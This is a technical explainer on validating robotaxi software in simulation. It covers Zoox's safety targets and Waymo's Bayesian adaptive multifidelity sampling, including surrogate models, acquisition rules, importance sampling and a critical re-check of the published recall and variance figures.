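Zoox's 2024 difficulty score, like Waymo's, ignores severity. The company now estimates how many miles its robotaxis will drive per collision, per injury and per fatality, and these estimates must meet its targets before any safety-relevant software release. Zoox acknowledges that such rates don't adequately cover rare situations in which a car must avoid a collision, because these situations barely change the estimates and seldom appear in driving logs. It therefore keeps a separate set of simulated tests for them, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a normal human driver. This means Zoox doesn't have to rely on one sample both to estimate the rates and to cover the rare cases.

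Simulation matters more to Zoox than to some of its competitors because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver can't supervise it on the road in the usual way. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Hommes said three million miles of real driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. Outsiders can't check this from what Zoox has published, because the company gives neither its numerical target nor its current rate, as The Next Web points out.

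The Next Web also reports that Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis three weeks before publishing its account, because one had missed thick smoke in Las Vegas and driven into the scene of a fire. The network that Farid and colleagues describe receives the positions and motion of road users, the signals and the road, but no information about smoke. Two segments that differed only in the smoke would get the same embedding and difficulty score, so no choice of K0 would make DICE more likely to select the dangerous one. Zoox uses closed-course tests for situations that depend on what the sensors can detect, because these situations are rare in the logs and hard to reproduce accurately in synthetic simulation.

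## How Waymo's adaptive method chooses the next segments to simulate

At the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning, Sinha and colleagues presented Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS), a method that uses each batch of simulation results to choose the next batch. Waymo's difficulty score and Zoox's DICE instead fix each segment's chance of selection before the new software has driven any of them, so the tester keeps drawing from the same list even if the first simulations reveal a weakness that earlier versions didn't have. "Bayesian" refers to a statistical model that starts with an estimate for every segment and revises it as results arrive. "Multifidelity" refers to the use of both simulations that take little computation and simulations that take a lot.

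Sinha and colleagues aim to find failures that are both likely and new, a goal they call rate-informed discovery. The tester also wants an unbiased estimate of the failure rate with as little error as possible.

BAMS has two stages. First, the tester simulates a few dozen segments and fits a model that predicts the results for the rest. The tester then uses these predictions to draw a much larger importance sample. The driving-data experiment used an archive of 44,911 segments. The first stage used the equivalent of 50 full simulations, and the second used about 2,250. The final sample contained about half of the failing segments.

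### Predicting the score of an unsimulated segment

The first stage needs a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's output and takes little computation to run. Sinha and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which assumes that segments with similar embeddings tend to have similar safety scores. Before any simulation, the model gives every segment the same expected score and the same high uncertainty. Each simulation result then moves the expected scores of segments with similar embeddings toward it and reduces their uncertainty, while predictions for segments with very different embeddings barely change.

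The model needs a rule for how quickly this influence fades with distance. Sinha and colleagues describe a popular one, the Matérn kernel, which in its usual form gives

correlation = (1 + √5 d + 5d²/3) × e^(−√5 d)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings after dividing each coordinate by its own length scale. The correlation is 1 at a distance of 0, 0.52 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. The tester refits the length scales to the results after every batch. A coordinate that hardly affects the score gets a long length scale, so differences along it have almost no effect on d.

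For an unsimulated segment x, the model predicts a normal distribution of possible scores, with

mean(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ f

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

The list f holds the results so far, each minus the starting average. K contains the covariances between the simulated segments, where a covariance is the correlation multiplied by the starting variance. k(x, X) contains the covariances between x and each simulated segment, and k(x, x) is the starting variance. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the results. The variance formula doesn't contain the results, so the tester can calculate, before running a simulation, how much it would narrow the margins.

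The segment's probability of failing is the part of this distribution that lies below the threshold γ:

p(x) = Φ((γ − mean(x)) / standard deviation(x))

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

An invented example with one simulation illustrates the formulas. The threshold is Waymo's 0.43 seconds, and the model initially predicts a shortest time to collision of 5 seconds for every segment, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The tester simulates one segment and gets 1 second, which narrowly passes.

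| Correlation with the simulated segment | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Probability of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 s | 2.00 s | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 4.6 s | 1.99 s | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 s | 1.73 s | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 s | 0.87 s | 13% |

After one close pass, the model's estimated probability of failure in the most similar segments is about twelve times as high. If the result had been 8 seconds instead, the model would have predicted 7.7 seconds for a segment with a correlation of 0.9, and that segment's estimated probability of failure would have been almost zero.

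### Measuring the remaining uncertainty

The tester now needs an acquisition rule, a formula for deciding what to simulate next. Sinha and colleagues choose the simulations that should make the estimated failure rate more certain. Always picking the segment with the highest p(x) tends to return more examples of a failure the tester already knows about.

They measure the uncertainty about one segment by

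h(x) = p(x) × (1 − p(x))

This is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. It is highest, at 0.25, when p(x) is 0.5, and only about 0.01 when p(x) is 0.01 or 0.99. Once the model's predicted failure probability for a group of segments is close to 1, the tester gains little by simulating more of them in this stage. Those segments can still enter the final sample, where a high p(x) makes selection likely.

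The average of h(x) over the archive limits how uncertain the estimated failure rate can be. To see why, let d(x) be 1 − p(x) if segment x fails and −p(x) if it passes. The error of the estimated rate is then the average of d(x) over all the segments. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

variance of the rate = expected value of (average of d(x))² ≤ expected value of the average of d(x)²

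The expected value of d(x)² for a single segment is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The right-hand side is therefore the average of h(x).

This bound can be very loose because it doesn't account for errors in different segments cancelling out. If all 44,911 segments had a 1% probability of failing, the bound on the standard deviation of the estimated rate would be 10 percentage points. If their outcomes were also independent, the actual standard deviation would be about 0.05 points. The average of h(x) is therefore not useful as a margin of error, and Sinha and colleagues use it only to compare candidates for simulation.

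The method uses the average of h(x), a looser measure than the exact variance, because it is much faster to compute, with only one calculation per segment. The exact variance depends on how the outcomes of every pair of segments are related, and 44,911 segments form about a billion pairs.

The rule comes from work on the reliability of engineered systems. In *Sequential design of computer experiments*, Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010) wanted to estimate small failure probabilities with few runs of a slow computer model. In their example, random testing needs 50,000 runs to estimate a failure probability of 0.2% to within about 10%, which takes 35 days at a minute per run. They developed a family of rules, called stepwise uncertainty reduction, that choose the run expected to leave the least uncertainty. One of these rules uses the average of p(1 − p). *Estimation of the volume of an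 excursion set of a Gaussian process* contains an earlier rule of the same kind.

### Why common, untested situations come first

To compare candidates, the tester has to predict how much uncertainty will remain after a simulation whose result is still unknown. A low score would raise the failure probabilities nearby and a high one would lower them. The Gaussian process gives a probability for each possible result, and the average over all of them has an exact formula:

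expected h(x) after the simulation = probability that Z₁ ≤ s and Z₂ ≤ −s

Here s is (γ − mean(x)) / standard deviation(x), as in the formula for p(x). Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation r − 1, where r is the share of the variance at x that would remain. If the simulation would reveal nothing about x, then r is 1, the two variables are independent, and the formula gives p(1 − p) as before. If it would settle the matter, r is 0 and so is the expected uncertainty. For a segment with a 50% chance of failing, the results are:

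| Correlation with the segment to be simulated | Share of variance left | Expected uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The tester adds up these reductions across the archive and simulates the segment with the largest total. Simulating an isolated segment with a 50% chance of failing removes 0.25 from the sum of h(x) and affects no other segment. In a group of 200 segments that each have a 50% chance of failing and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, simulating one segment removes its own 0.25 and about 0.04 from each of the other 199, for a total of 8.3. This is 33 times the reduction from the isolated segment, so the tester would choose a segment from the group first.

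After a few simulations in the group, less uncertainty remains there, so the method picks the next segment from elsewhere. The rule favors failures that are both likely and new, because dense regions of the archive correspond to common situations and regions far from earlier tests still have most of their uncertainty.

"New" here means far from earlier tests in the embedding, not necessarily having a new cause. As with Zoox's clusters, one software fault can appear in several distant regions, and the tester would explore each as if it were new. The rule also gives no extra value to rare kinds of failure. A dangerous segment that resembles nothing else in the archive can contribute at most 0.25 to the sum, so the tester is unlikely to simulate it in this stage. This is reasonable for estimating the failure rate, but a tester who wants an example of every failure mode would need another way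 to find such segments.

### Choosing a whole batch

Developers run many simulations at once, so the tester has to choose a whole batch before seeing any of its results. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose a batch of 15 from 44,911 segments, which is too many to search. Sinha and colleagues instead build the batch greedily. They pick the best single segment, then repeatedly add the segment that contributes most to those already chosen, until the batch is full.

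The method can choose the second segment before the first has been simulated, because the variance formula depends only on which segments the tester simulates, not on the results. Once the first segment is in the batch, the formula gives a lower uncertainty for similar segments, so adding a near-duplicate helps little. This spreads the batch over different situations. Choosing greedily, one segment at a time, does not always produce the best batch, because a different pair of segments can be more useful than the best single segment and its best partner.

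Even greedy selection is slow. At each step, the tester calculates how simulating each remaining segment would change the uncertainty of every other segment, which involves about two billion pairs. Sinha and colleagues reuse results from the previous step, so selecting a batch of m segments takes time proportional to mN² rather than m³N². Using the exact variance instead of the average of h(x) would take time proportional to mN³.

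They save more time by splitting the archive into six clusters and searching each one separately. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide each embedding coordinate by its fitted length scale, so that ordinary distance approximates the distance the model uses.
2. Group the segments with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, starting with more than six clusters and merging the smallest into their neighbors.
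3. In each cluster, choose segments greedily, with a budget proportional to the size of the cluster and somewhat larger than its share of the batch.
4. Compare the next candidate from each cluster, take the one that reduces uncertainty most, and repeat until the batch is full.

With six equal clusters, each search covers a sixth of the segments and a sixth of the batch, so the total work falls by a factor of 36. Sinha and colleagues measured a 17-fold speedup, and recall remained competitive. However, the search ignores what a simulation in one cluster would reveal about segments in another. Unlike the clusters in DICE, these only save computing time, and nothing guarantees that each one gets a test.

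Bect and colleagues instead leave out the points whose outcome the model can already predict with confidence. They report that performance barely changes when they keep as few as 200 uncertain points.

### Cheap simulations with an error term

A simulation that uses less compute can be worth running even if its result is inaccurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest replacing the full planner with a simplified copy, or using traffic that doesn't react to the car. In their experiment, they took the simpler approach of using fewer rollouts, which are separate simulated continuations from the same starting scene. For the full score, they took the shortest time to collision in each of a segment's 32 rollouts, then the 25th percentile of those values. For the low-compute score, they did the same with 5 of the rollouts, chosen at random, which takes 5/32, or about 16%, of the compute.

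The model treats a cheap score as the full score plus an error:

cheap score(x) = full score(x) + error(x)

The error has its own Gaussian process, which is independent of the one for the full score and has a starting average of zero. The tester estimates from the results how large the errors tend to be and how similar they are in neighboring segments. This model requires little prior knowledge of how the two kinds of simulation are related. The starting average of zero is not quite right for these scores. By the most common definition, the 25th percentile of five values is the second lowest, which on average lies about a third of the way up the distribution. A score that takes less computation will therefore tend to look slightly safer than a full one, and the model has to learn this from the data.

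When both kinds of simulation are available, the tester picks the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty per unit of cost. (The published formula divides only one of its two terms by the cost, but Sinha and colleagues explain that they mean to divide the whole reduction.) Which kind wins depends on how much the model already knows. Consider a segment with a 50% chance of failing and a cheap score whose error has a standard deviation of 1 second:

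| Uncertainty about the full score | Reduction from a cheap run | Cheap run, per unit of cost | Full run, per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.148 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 s | 0.022 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

These figures count only the segment itself, but they show the general pattern. Runs that take little compute are good for a first look at unknown regions, and full runs are worth the extra compute where the model needs to separate narrow passes from narrow failures. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022), which estimates accident rates for automated vehicles with a similar model, found the same pattern. Its low-fidelity tests were scattered across the range of scenarios, while its high-fidelity tests were concentrated along the boundary where accidents begin.

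Stroh, Bect and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential design of multi-fidelity computer experiments*, set out the general principle of dividing the expected reduction by the computation required. They tested it on a simple function with a high-fidelity version and a low-fidelity version that required a quarter of the computation. Low-fidelity runs alone brought no significant improvement because they could not show where the high-fidelity function crossed the threshold. A mixture chosen by the rule did better on average than high-fidelity runs alone. Given enough computation for nine high-fidelity runs, the rule chose between two and five of them in 51 of 60 repetitions and used the remaining computation for low-fidelity runs.

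Stroh and colleagues also point out a weakness that BAMS shares. The rule chooses simulations for what they reveal about the failures, without counting what they reveal about how the low-fidelity and high-fidelity scores are related. A tester with a small budget may therefore rely on low-fidelity results without having adequately checked how far they can be trusted.

### Two failure regions in two dimensions

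Sinha and colleagues illustrate the method with an artificial archive of 20,000 points. Each point has two coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero, so most points lie near the middle. The score of a point is

f(x) = | |x₁| − 1.95 | + | x₂ − 1.95 |

and a point fails when its score is 0.56 or less. The failures lie in two diamond-shaped regions, one at the top left of the plane and one at the top right, and make up 0.5% of the points, or about 100.

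For a plot of the selected points, they used only full simulations, with 10 in the first batch and 50 in each of the next two:

- **Batch 1** is random. Ten random points have only a 5% chance of including a failure, so the tester will usually see none. The scores are still informative, because they fall steadily toward the two diamonds. A point in the middle scores 3.9, while one at (1, 1) scores 1.9.
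- **Batch 2** goes mostly to the top left and top right. The model now expects low scores there, but it has few results from those areas and can't tell where the failures begin.
- **Batch 3** follows the edges of the diamonds. By this time the model is fairly sure about the points well inside and well outside, and the largest values of h(x) lie along the boundary.

The comparison of methods used much smaller batches, with budgets of 10, 5 and 5 full simulations. An approximate simulation counted as 0.1 of a full one and added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the score. The final sample had 200 points, twice the number of failures. The last column gives the relative variance, the variance of the estimated failure rate divided by the square of the true rate.

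| How the first-stage points were chosen | Cheap simulations | Share of failures found | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition rule (BAMS) | Yes | 100% | 0.020 |
| Acquisition rule | No | 92% | 0.039 |
| At random | Yes | 54% | 0.298 |
| At random | No | 39% | 0.394 |
| No model, random final sample | No | 1% | 7.10 |

The acquisition rule increased the share of failures found more than low-compute simulations did. Random selection without low-compute simulations found 39% of failures. Replacing random selection with the acquisition rule raised this to 92%, while adding low-compute simulations to random selection raised it to 54%. A relative variance of 0.020 corresponds to a standard error of about 14% of the true rate.

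The last row overstates the error of random testing because Sinha and colleagues weighted that sample by random scores. A uniform random sample of 200 points would have a relative variance of about 1.0, still 50 times that of BAMS. The 100% in the first row is possible only if the sampler never draws the same point twice. With repeats, 200 draws would find about 87 of the 100 failures even if every draw hit a failure.

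The example is also easier than real driving. It has two coordinates, a score that slopes smoothly toward the failures, and only two failure regions, each holding about 50 points. If each region is one failure mode, a tester who finds one failing point in each reaches a mode recall of 100% with a segment recall of about 2%. The experiment shows that the rule can map failure regions accurately with few simulations, but it is a weak test of whether the rule can find many small regions.

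### The final sample

After the last batch, the model predicts a failure probability p(x) for every segment. The tester draws the importance sample by picking each segment with a probability proportional to p(x)^2.5. A segment with a 50% predicted chance of failing is therefore 316 times as likely to be picked as one with a 5% chance. The weights described earlier correct for this uneven selection, so the estimated failure rate is right on average even if the model's predictions are poor.

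Sinha and colleagues tried several exponents and kept the one with the lowest relative variance. If the model's probabilities were accurate, an exponent of 0.5 would give the lowest expected variance, for the same reason that the best allocation among Zoox's clusters follows the square root of their failure rates. The chosen exponent was much higher, which suggests that the model gave too many safe segments a substantial probability of failure, and that the sampler did better by concentrating on the highest-ranked segments.

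A high exponent is dangerous when the model assigns a very low failure probability to segments that do fail. A segment with a 50% predicted chance of failure is about 18,000 times more likely to be sampled than one with a 1% chance, so the final sample will almost always miss a failure mode in a region where the model predicts safety. The estimate will then be too low, as happened with the two unflagged failures in the earlier example of importance sampling.

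Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, guard against this by mixing the model-guided distribution with the original one, so that the sampler keeps exploring everywhere. They also object to two-stage methods because the simulations that train the model do not count toward the final estimate. This waste is small in BAMS, where training takes about 2% of the total computation.

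The larger loss in BAMS comes from the fixed sampling in its second stage, which Sinha and colleagues list as a limitation. In that stage, the tester chooses about 2,250 simulations using a model fitted to about 50 simulations' worth of data. If the first few hundred reveal a group of failures that the model had missed, the tester doesn't use those results to redirect the rest. In Renganathan and Booth's method, each new result updates both the model and the sampling probabilities, and all the earlier samples stay in the estimate. Sinha and colleagues suggest sequential Monte Carlo, another family of methods that adjusts the sampling in steps.

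### Pass-or-fail results and long embeddings

BAMS needs a safety score that varies continuously, such as time to collision. In the artificial example, the tester could find the two diamonds because passing points near them had low scores. Recording only "pass" or "fail" would discard most of that information. At a failure rate of 1%, a first batch of 20 random segments has an 82% chance of containing no failures. The model would then have 20 identical results and no basis for choosing one part of the archive over another. A developer who counts only collisions, as Farid and colleagues do, would need to add a measure of how close the car came to colliding. A continuous score also lets the developer change the threshold γ without fitting a new model.

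The other main limitation is the length of the embedding. Sinha and colleagues trained a second network to compress Waymo's 512 numbers to 12 before fitting the Gaussian process. They say this was necessary to keep the computation tractable, but long embeddings also cause a statistical problem. If two segments differ by half a length scale in each of 12 coordinates, they are 1.7 length scales apart and their correlation is about 0.2. With the same difference in each of 512 coordinates, they are 11.3 length scales apart and their correlation is practically zero. The Gaussian process would then treat all segments as unrelated, so simulating one would not help predict the results of the others.

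Even the compressed embedding, with 12 numbers, is large for so little data. Bect and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of ten initial simulations per dimension, which would mean 120 for the compressed embedding and 5,120 for the original. Sinha and colleagues began with a budget of 20 full simulations.

Compression can also remove details that help predict failures. If the 12 numbers don't distinguish a cyclist from a motorcyclist, and the software fails only around cyclists, passes and failures will have similar embeddings and the model can do no better than predict their average. The embedding also describes only the start of the segment, so a hazard that first appears several seconds later affects the score but isn't in the model's input.

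Newer work suggests that such heavy compression may not be necessary. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, found that ordinary Gaussian processes work far better with many coordinates if the model's initial assumptions favor longer length scales. In the example above, length scales 6.5 times as long would bring the distance across 512 coordinates back to 1.7. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trace many earlier failures to poor starting values for the length scales, which prevent the fitting procedure from improving them. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that a much simpler model, a modified linear one, can rival the most sophisticated methods.

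All three papers deal with optimization, which aims to find a single best point. A tester looking for failures has to map every region below the threshold, and a model that works well for optimization may do this badly. A plain linear model of the artificial example could represent the fall in scores toward the top of the plane, but not two separate diamonds. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAMS deteriorated at 170 evaluations in one later test on driving data, which used embeddings of 384 numbers, and attributes this to the difficulty of scaling Gaussian processes.

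## How recall was measured in the Waymo experiment

Like Farid and colleagues at Zoox, Sinha and colleagues measured recall on an archive in which every segment already had simulation results. They fitted each model only to the results of the segments it had selected, then used the full set of results to count the failures the model had found and missed.

### 44,911 segments and 449 failures

The segments come from the test data of a public competition to build simulated road users that behave like real ones (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*). Each 9.1-second segment has 1.1 seconds of recorded history and 8 seconds for the simulator to fill in. Sinha and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each of 44,911 segments, or about 1.4 million simulated drives. The planner in these rollouts predicts the movements of every road user, so the other traffic does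 not simply repeat its recorded path.

Because the score is the 25th percentile of the shortest times to collision, a segment fails only if the car came within 0.43 seconds of a collision in at least about a quarter of its 32 rollouts. Using the percentile keeps a few odd rollouts from deciding the result. But a segment also passes if the car crashes in five rollouts and drives safely in the other 27, and a developer would probably want to know about a one-in-six chance of a crash.

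The failure rate of 1%, or pN ≈ 449, doesn't measure how safe the planner is, because it follows from the choice of threshold. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built the dataset underlying the archive by searching a far larger body of driving for interactions such as merges, unprotected turns and close encounters with cyclists. Uneventful driving, which makes up most of a real archive, is therefore scarcer in this one, so a method has fewer obviously safe segments to rule out.

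Some of the segments also overlap. Montali and colleagues report that the dataset's 9.1-second segments come from 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each. The test set has 15% of the recordings and 44,920 segments, or about three per recording. Three 9.1-second segments can't fit into 20 seconds without overlapping, so a single near-collision may appear in two of them and count as two failing segments.

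### Ranking the archive after each batch

Every method started with a random batch on a budget of 20 full simulations, followed by two batches on a budget of 15 each. A low-compute simulation uses 5 rollouts instead of 32, so a budget of 20 full simulations allowed up to 128 low-compute ones. After each batch, Sinha and colleagues refitted the surrogate models and ranked all the segments by their predicted probability of failing.

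They then drew a retention-recall curve for each ranking. Retention is the number of segments kept from the top of the list, and recall is the share of all failures that those segments include. They give retention as a multiple of pN, so a retention of 1 means the top 449 segments and a retention of 5 means the top 2,246. A perfect ranking would reach 100% recall at a retention of 1, while a random ranking would reach about 5% at a retention of 5.

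This scale makes it easy to calculate precision:

precision = recall / retention, with retention in multiples of pN

After the first batch, methods using the same kinds of simulation had similar curves because they had simulated the same random segments. After the second, BAMS was well ahead of the version that chose segments at random. After the third, BAMS reached 80% recall at a retention of 5, more than 10% ahead of any other method.

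The precision at that point is 80% / 5 = 16%. The top 2,246 segments include about 359 failures and 1,887 segments that pass, and the remaining 42,665 segments contain the other 90 failures. The highest possible precision at this retention is 20%, because there are only 449 failures to find.

The segments each method chose to simulate also changed from batch to batch. The table gives their average score, which is the time to collision in seconds. A lower score means more dangerous driving.

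| How the method chose segments after the first batch | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition rule, with low-compute simulations (BAMS) | 4.99 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Acquisition rule, full simulations only | 6.55 | 2.27 | 3.19 |
| At random, with low-compute simulations | 4.99 | 6.09 | 5.86 |
| At random, full simulations only | 6.55 | 6.34 | 4.53 |
| By difficulty score | 6.55 | 6.47 | 7.37 |
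| Cross-entropy method | 6.55 | 2.91 | 2.20 |

The acquisition rule and the cross-entropy method, an older technique described below, moved quickly toward dangerous segments. The segments selected by the difficulty score were no more dangerous on average than random ones, which helps explain the score's poor results in the rest of the experiment. One possible reason is that the score came from failures of other planner versions. Another is that Ettinger and colleagues had already removed much of the easy driving that such a score can rule out.

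### Recall in an importance sample

Sinha and colleagues point out that a developer can't draw a retention-recall curve in practice, because it requires simulating every segment in full. Their second measure uses only simulations that a developer could realistically run. After the third batch, they drew an importance sample of 5pN, or about 2,246 segments, and counted how many of the 449 failures it contained. They repeated the draw 200 times, and BAMS found 51.1% of the failures on average, or about 230 segments.

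This is well below 80%, even though both figures use the same predictions and about the same number of simulations. A developer who works down the ranked list tests each of the top 2,246 segments once. A random sample leaves out some of those segments, includes others from further down and may draw the same segment twice. If the sampler drew 2,246 times, with equal probability, from the top 2,246 segments, with repeats allowed, it would reach 63% of them, and recall would fall from 80% to about 51%. The real sampler draws the highest-ranked segments more often, so the close match with the published figure is partly a coincidence.

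The developer accepts lower recall in exchange for an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The table lists the results for all eight methods. Its last column, the square root of the relative variance, shows the typical error of the estimate as a share of the true rate.

| Method | First stage | Segment recall | 100 × relative variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMS | Acquisition rule, surrogate model, low-compute simulations | 51.1% | 0.851 | 9% |
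| MCM-GP | Random choice, surrogate model, low-compute simulations | 46.0% | 1.43 | 12% |
| BAS | Acquisition rule, surrogate model | 38.8% | 0.969 | 10% |
| MC-GP | Random choice, surrogate model | 36.8% | 5.70 | 24% |
| DS-GP | Choice by difficulty score, surrogate model | 31.5% | 3.67 | 19% |
| CE | Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 4.43 | 21% |
| DS | No surrogate model, final sample by difficulty score | 5.1% | 5.40 | 23% |
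| MC | No surrogate model, final sample by random scores | 4.8% | 13.5 | 37% |

### Where the gain comes from

Most of the improvement in recall comes from using a surrogate model. Random sampling finds 4.8% of the failures, and BAMS improves on this by 46 percentage points. Fitting a surrogate model to 50 randomly chosen simulations accounts for 32 of those points, raising recall to 36.8%. Choosing the simulations with the acquisition rule instead of at random adds only 2 points. Keeping the random choice but adding low-compute simulations adds 9 points, for a recall of 46.0%, and using the acquisition rule as well raises recall to 51.1%.

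The acquisition rule affected recall much less in the Waymo experiment than in the artificial example with two failure regions, where it made the largest difference, raising recall from 39% to 92%. Fifty random segments contain an average of 0.5 failures, so the model can't have learned much from failures. It probably learned which kinds of traffic bring road users close together, and a few dozen random segments may be enough for that. If so, part of the recall comes from recognizing crowded scenes rather than from locating particular faults in the software.

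The rule is more useful for estimating the failure rate, which is what Sinha and colleagues designed it to do. With full simulations only, it cuts the relative variance (multiplied by 100, as in the table) from 5.70 to 0.97. A developer who wants examples of failures could therefore choose the first simulations at random and lose little, but one who also needs the failure rate has a stronger reason to use the rule.

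The 2-point gain in recall is also less certain than it seems from the published standard errors, which are around 0.1 points. Random variation in the final sample alone would produce errors of about that size over 200 draws, so the published errors may leave out most of the variation that comes from starting with a different 20 segments.

The difficulty score did not help even when combined with a surrogate model. Using it to choose the training simulations gave a recall of 31.5%, lower than the 36.8% from choosing them at random.

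Sinha and colleagues also tuned BAMS on the same fully simulated archive they used to evaluate it. They compared different numbers of clusters, exponents for the final sampler and numbers of rollouts in a low-compute simulation, and judged each setting by recall or relative variance after the third batch. This probably makes the results for BAMS somewhat optimistic. A developer with a new software version would have to either simulate the whole archive to repeat the tuning or rely on settings from an earlier version.

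### Why the cross-entropy method found so few failures

The cross-entropy method learns where to sample by repeatedly fitting a probability distribution to the most dangerous results so far. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) names the rarity of failures as a major difficulty for it, since the early samples contain few failures to learn from. Sinha and colleagues used a version that works as follows:

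1. Draw points from a bell-shaped distribution over the 12-number embeddings, and simulate the recorded segments closest to them.
2. Keep the five segments with the shortest times to collision.
3. Move the center of the distribution to the average of those five, and set its width in each coordinate from their spread.
4. Repeat with the next batch, then use the final distribution to score the whole archive.

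The average time to collision of the selected segments fell from 6.55 seconds in the first batch to 2.20 in the third, an improvement by that measure, but the final sample contained only 9.6% of the failures. Sinha and colleagues explain that the method had narrowed its selection to only some of the failure regions.

A distribution with a single peak can't cover two distant regions without also covering the safe segments between them. If most of the five segments happen to come from one region, the distribution moves there and becomes narrower. The next batch then comes mostly from the same region, and the method is unlikely to find the other. The small budget makes this worse, because the method has to estimate a center and a width for each of the 12 coordinates, 24 numbers in all, from five segments.

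The same problem appears outside driving. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses an artificial problem with three failure regions. The search can easily miss one of them, which makes the estimated failure probability wrong. The paper proposes using a distribution with heavier tails, so that the search continues to sample far from the failures it has already found.

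The cross-entropy method has done better in driving simulation with different settings. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) reports that it produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous scenarios as random simulation and reduced the variance of the estimated rate by a factor of 2 to 16. The Waymo result is therefore evidence only against a single-peaked version of the method trained on about 50 simulations.

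### Checking the fifteenfold reduction in variance

Sinha and colleagues state that BAMS finds 10 times as many issues as random sampling and gives estimates with 15 times less variance. The first figure comes from recalls of 51.1% for BAMS and 4.8% for random sampling. The second comes from relative variances of 0.851 and 13.5, but 13.5 is much higher than ordinary random testing would give.

With K uniform random draws, the estimated failure rate is the share of the draws that fail. Its variance is p(1 − p)/K, so

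relative variance = (1 − p) / (K × p) = 0.99 / (2,246 × 0.01) = 0.044

Multiplied by 100, as in the table, this is 4.4, whereas the published figure is 13.5. The difference is probably because, as in the artificial example, Sinha and colleagues weighted the baseline sample by random scores instead of drawing it uniformly. If the average score is 0.5, a segment with a score of 0.01 is 50 times less likely than average to be sampled, but if it is sampled and fails, its importance weight makes it count as 50 failures. Such weights add noise but no information. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a typical set of scores would give a figure of about 14 to 18, which is close to the published one.

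Compared with uniform sampling, BAMS reduces the variance by a factor of about 5 instead of 15. Sinha and colleagues do not report the factor of 5, which is recalculated from their published numbers. The reduction is still large, since a developer would need about 11,600 uniform draws to match the precision of BAMS. The tenfold gain in failures found hardly changes, because uniform sampling would also find about 5% of the failures.

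The recalculated baseline also changes how some of the other methods compare with uniform sampling. Sampling by difficulty score, at 5.40, estimates the failure rate less precisely than uniform sampling, and the cross-entropy method, at 4.43, estimates it no more precisely than uniform sampling. The surrogate model trained on random segments finds more than seven times as many failures as random sampling, but its figure of 5.70 does not indicate a better estimate. The standard error of 2.39 on that figure makes the comparison uncertain.

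A more demanding comparison is with multilevel splitting, an established method for rare events. It starts with a set of random cases, then repeatedly discards the safest and replaces them with altered copies of the rest, until the remaining cases are failures. Sinha and colleagues calculate that matching the precision of BAMS would take at least 2,973 simulations with this method, about 30% more than the 2,296 BAMS used across both stages. They expect the actual difference to be larger, because an altered copy of a recorded segment is usually not in the archive, and finding a suitable replacement would take more simulations.

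Relative variance can also be misleadingly low if a sampler almost never reaches some failure region, because nearly all its estimates will then agree. This could make both the cross-entropy method and BAMS look more precise than they are.

### Segments, near-collisions and failure modes

The retention-recall curves measure how many failing segments a method finds, although Sinha and colleagues describe them as showing how well it finds "failure modes". At 80% recall, BAMS has ranked about 359 of the 449 failing segments near the top, but these could belong to many failure modes or only a few. The failures are near-collisions by the time-to-collision score, so some may involve no contact.

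The overlapping segments add to the difference. Suppose each near-collision appeared in exactly two segments and the sampler found each segment independently with a probability of 51%. It would then find at least one of the two segments for 76% of near-collisions, so its recall of separate events would be 76%, compared with a segment recall of 51%. If it always found both segments or neither, the two recalls would be equal.

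The published evidence on variety is a few pictures. Sinha and colleagues picked five segments that BAMS had simulated and five that the random-choice version had simulated, using a procedure that favors segments unlike one another. The BAMS examples include busy intersections, pedestrians and cyclists, while the others differ mainly in the type of road. This suggests that BAMS explores more varied traffic, but five pictures aren't enough to show how many kinds of failure it found.

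### Estimating recall without simulating everything

A developer with a new software version knows how many failures a search has found, but not how many are in the archive. The simplest solution is to use the estimate from the importance sample:

estimated recall = failing segments found / (estimated failure rate × N)

In the Waymo experiment, BAMS found about 230 failing segments. Its estimate of the total number of failing segments would average 449, with a standard error of 41. The calculated recall would be 47% if the estimate were one standard error too high and 56% if it were one standard error too low. Calculating this range requires no further simulations.

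The weakness of this estimate is that its numerator and denominator come from the same sample. Suppose the model gave 100 of the 449 failing segments such low probabilities that the sampler almost never selected them. The estimated total would usually be around 349, and the developer would report a recall of 66% when the true figure was 51%.

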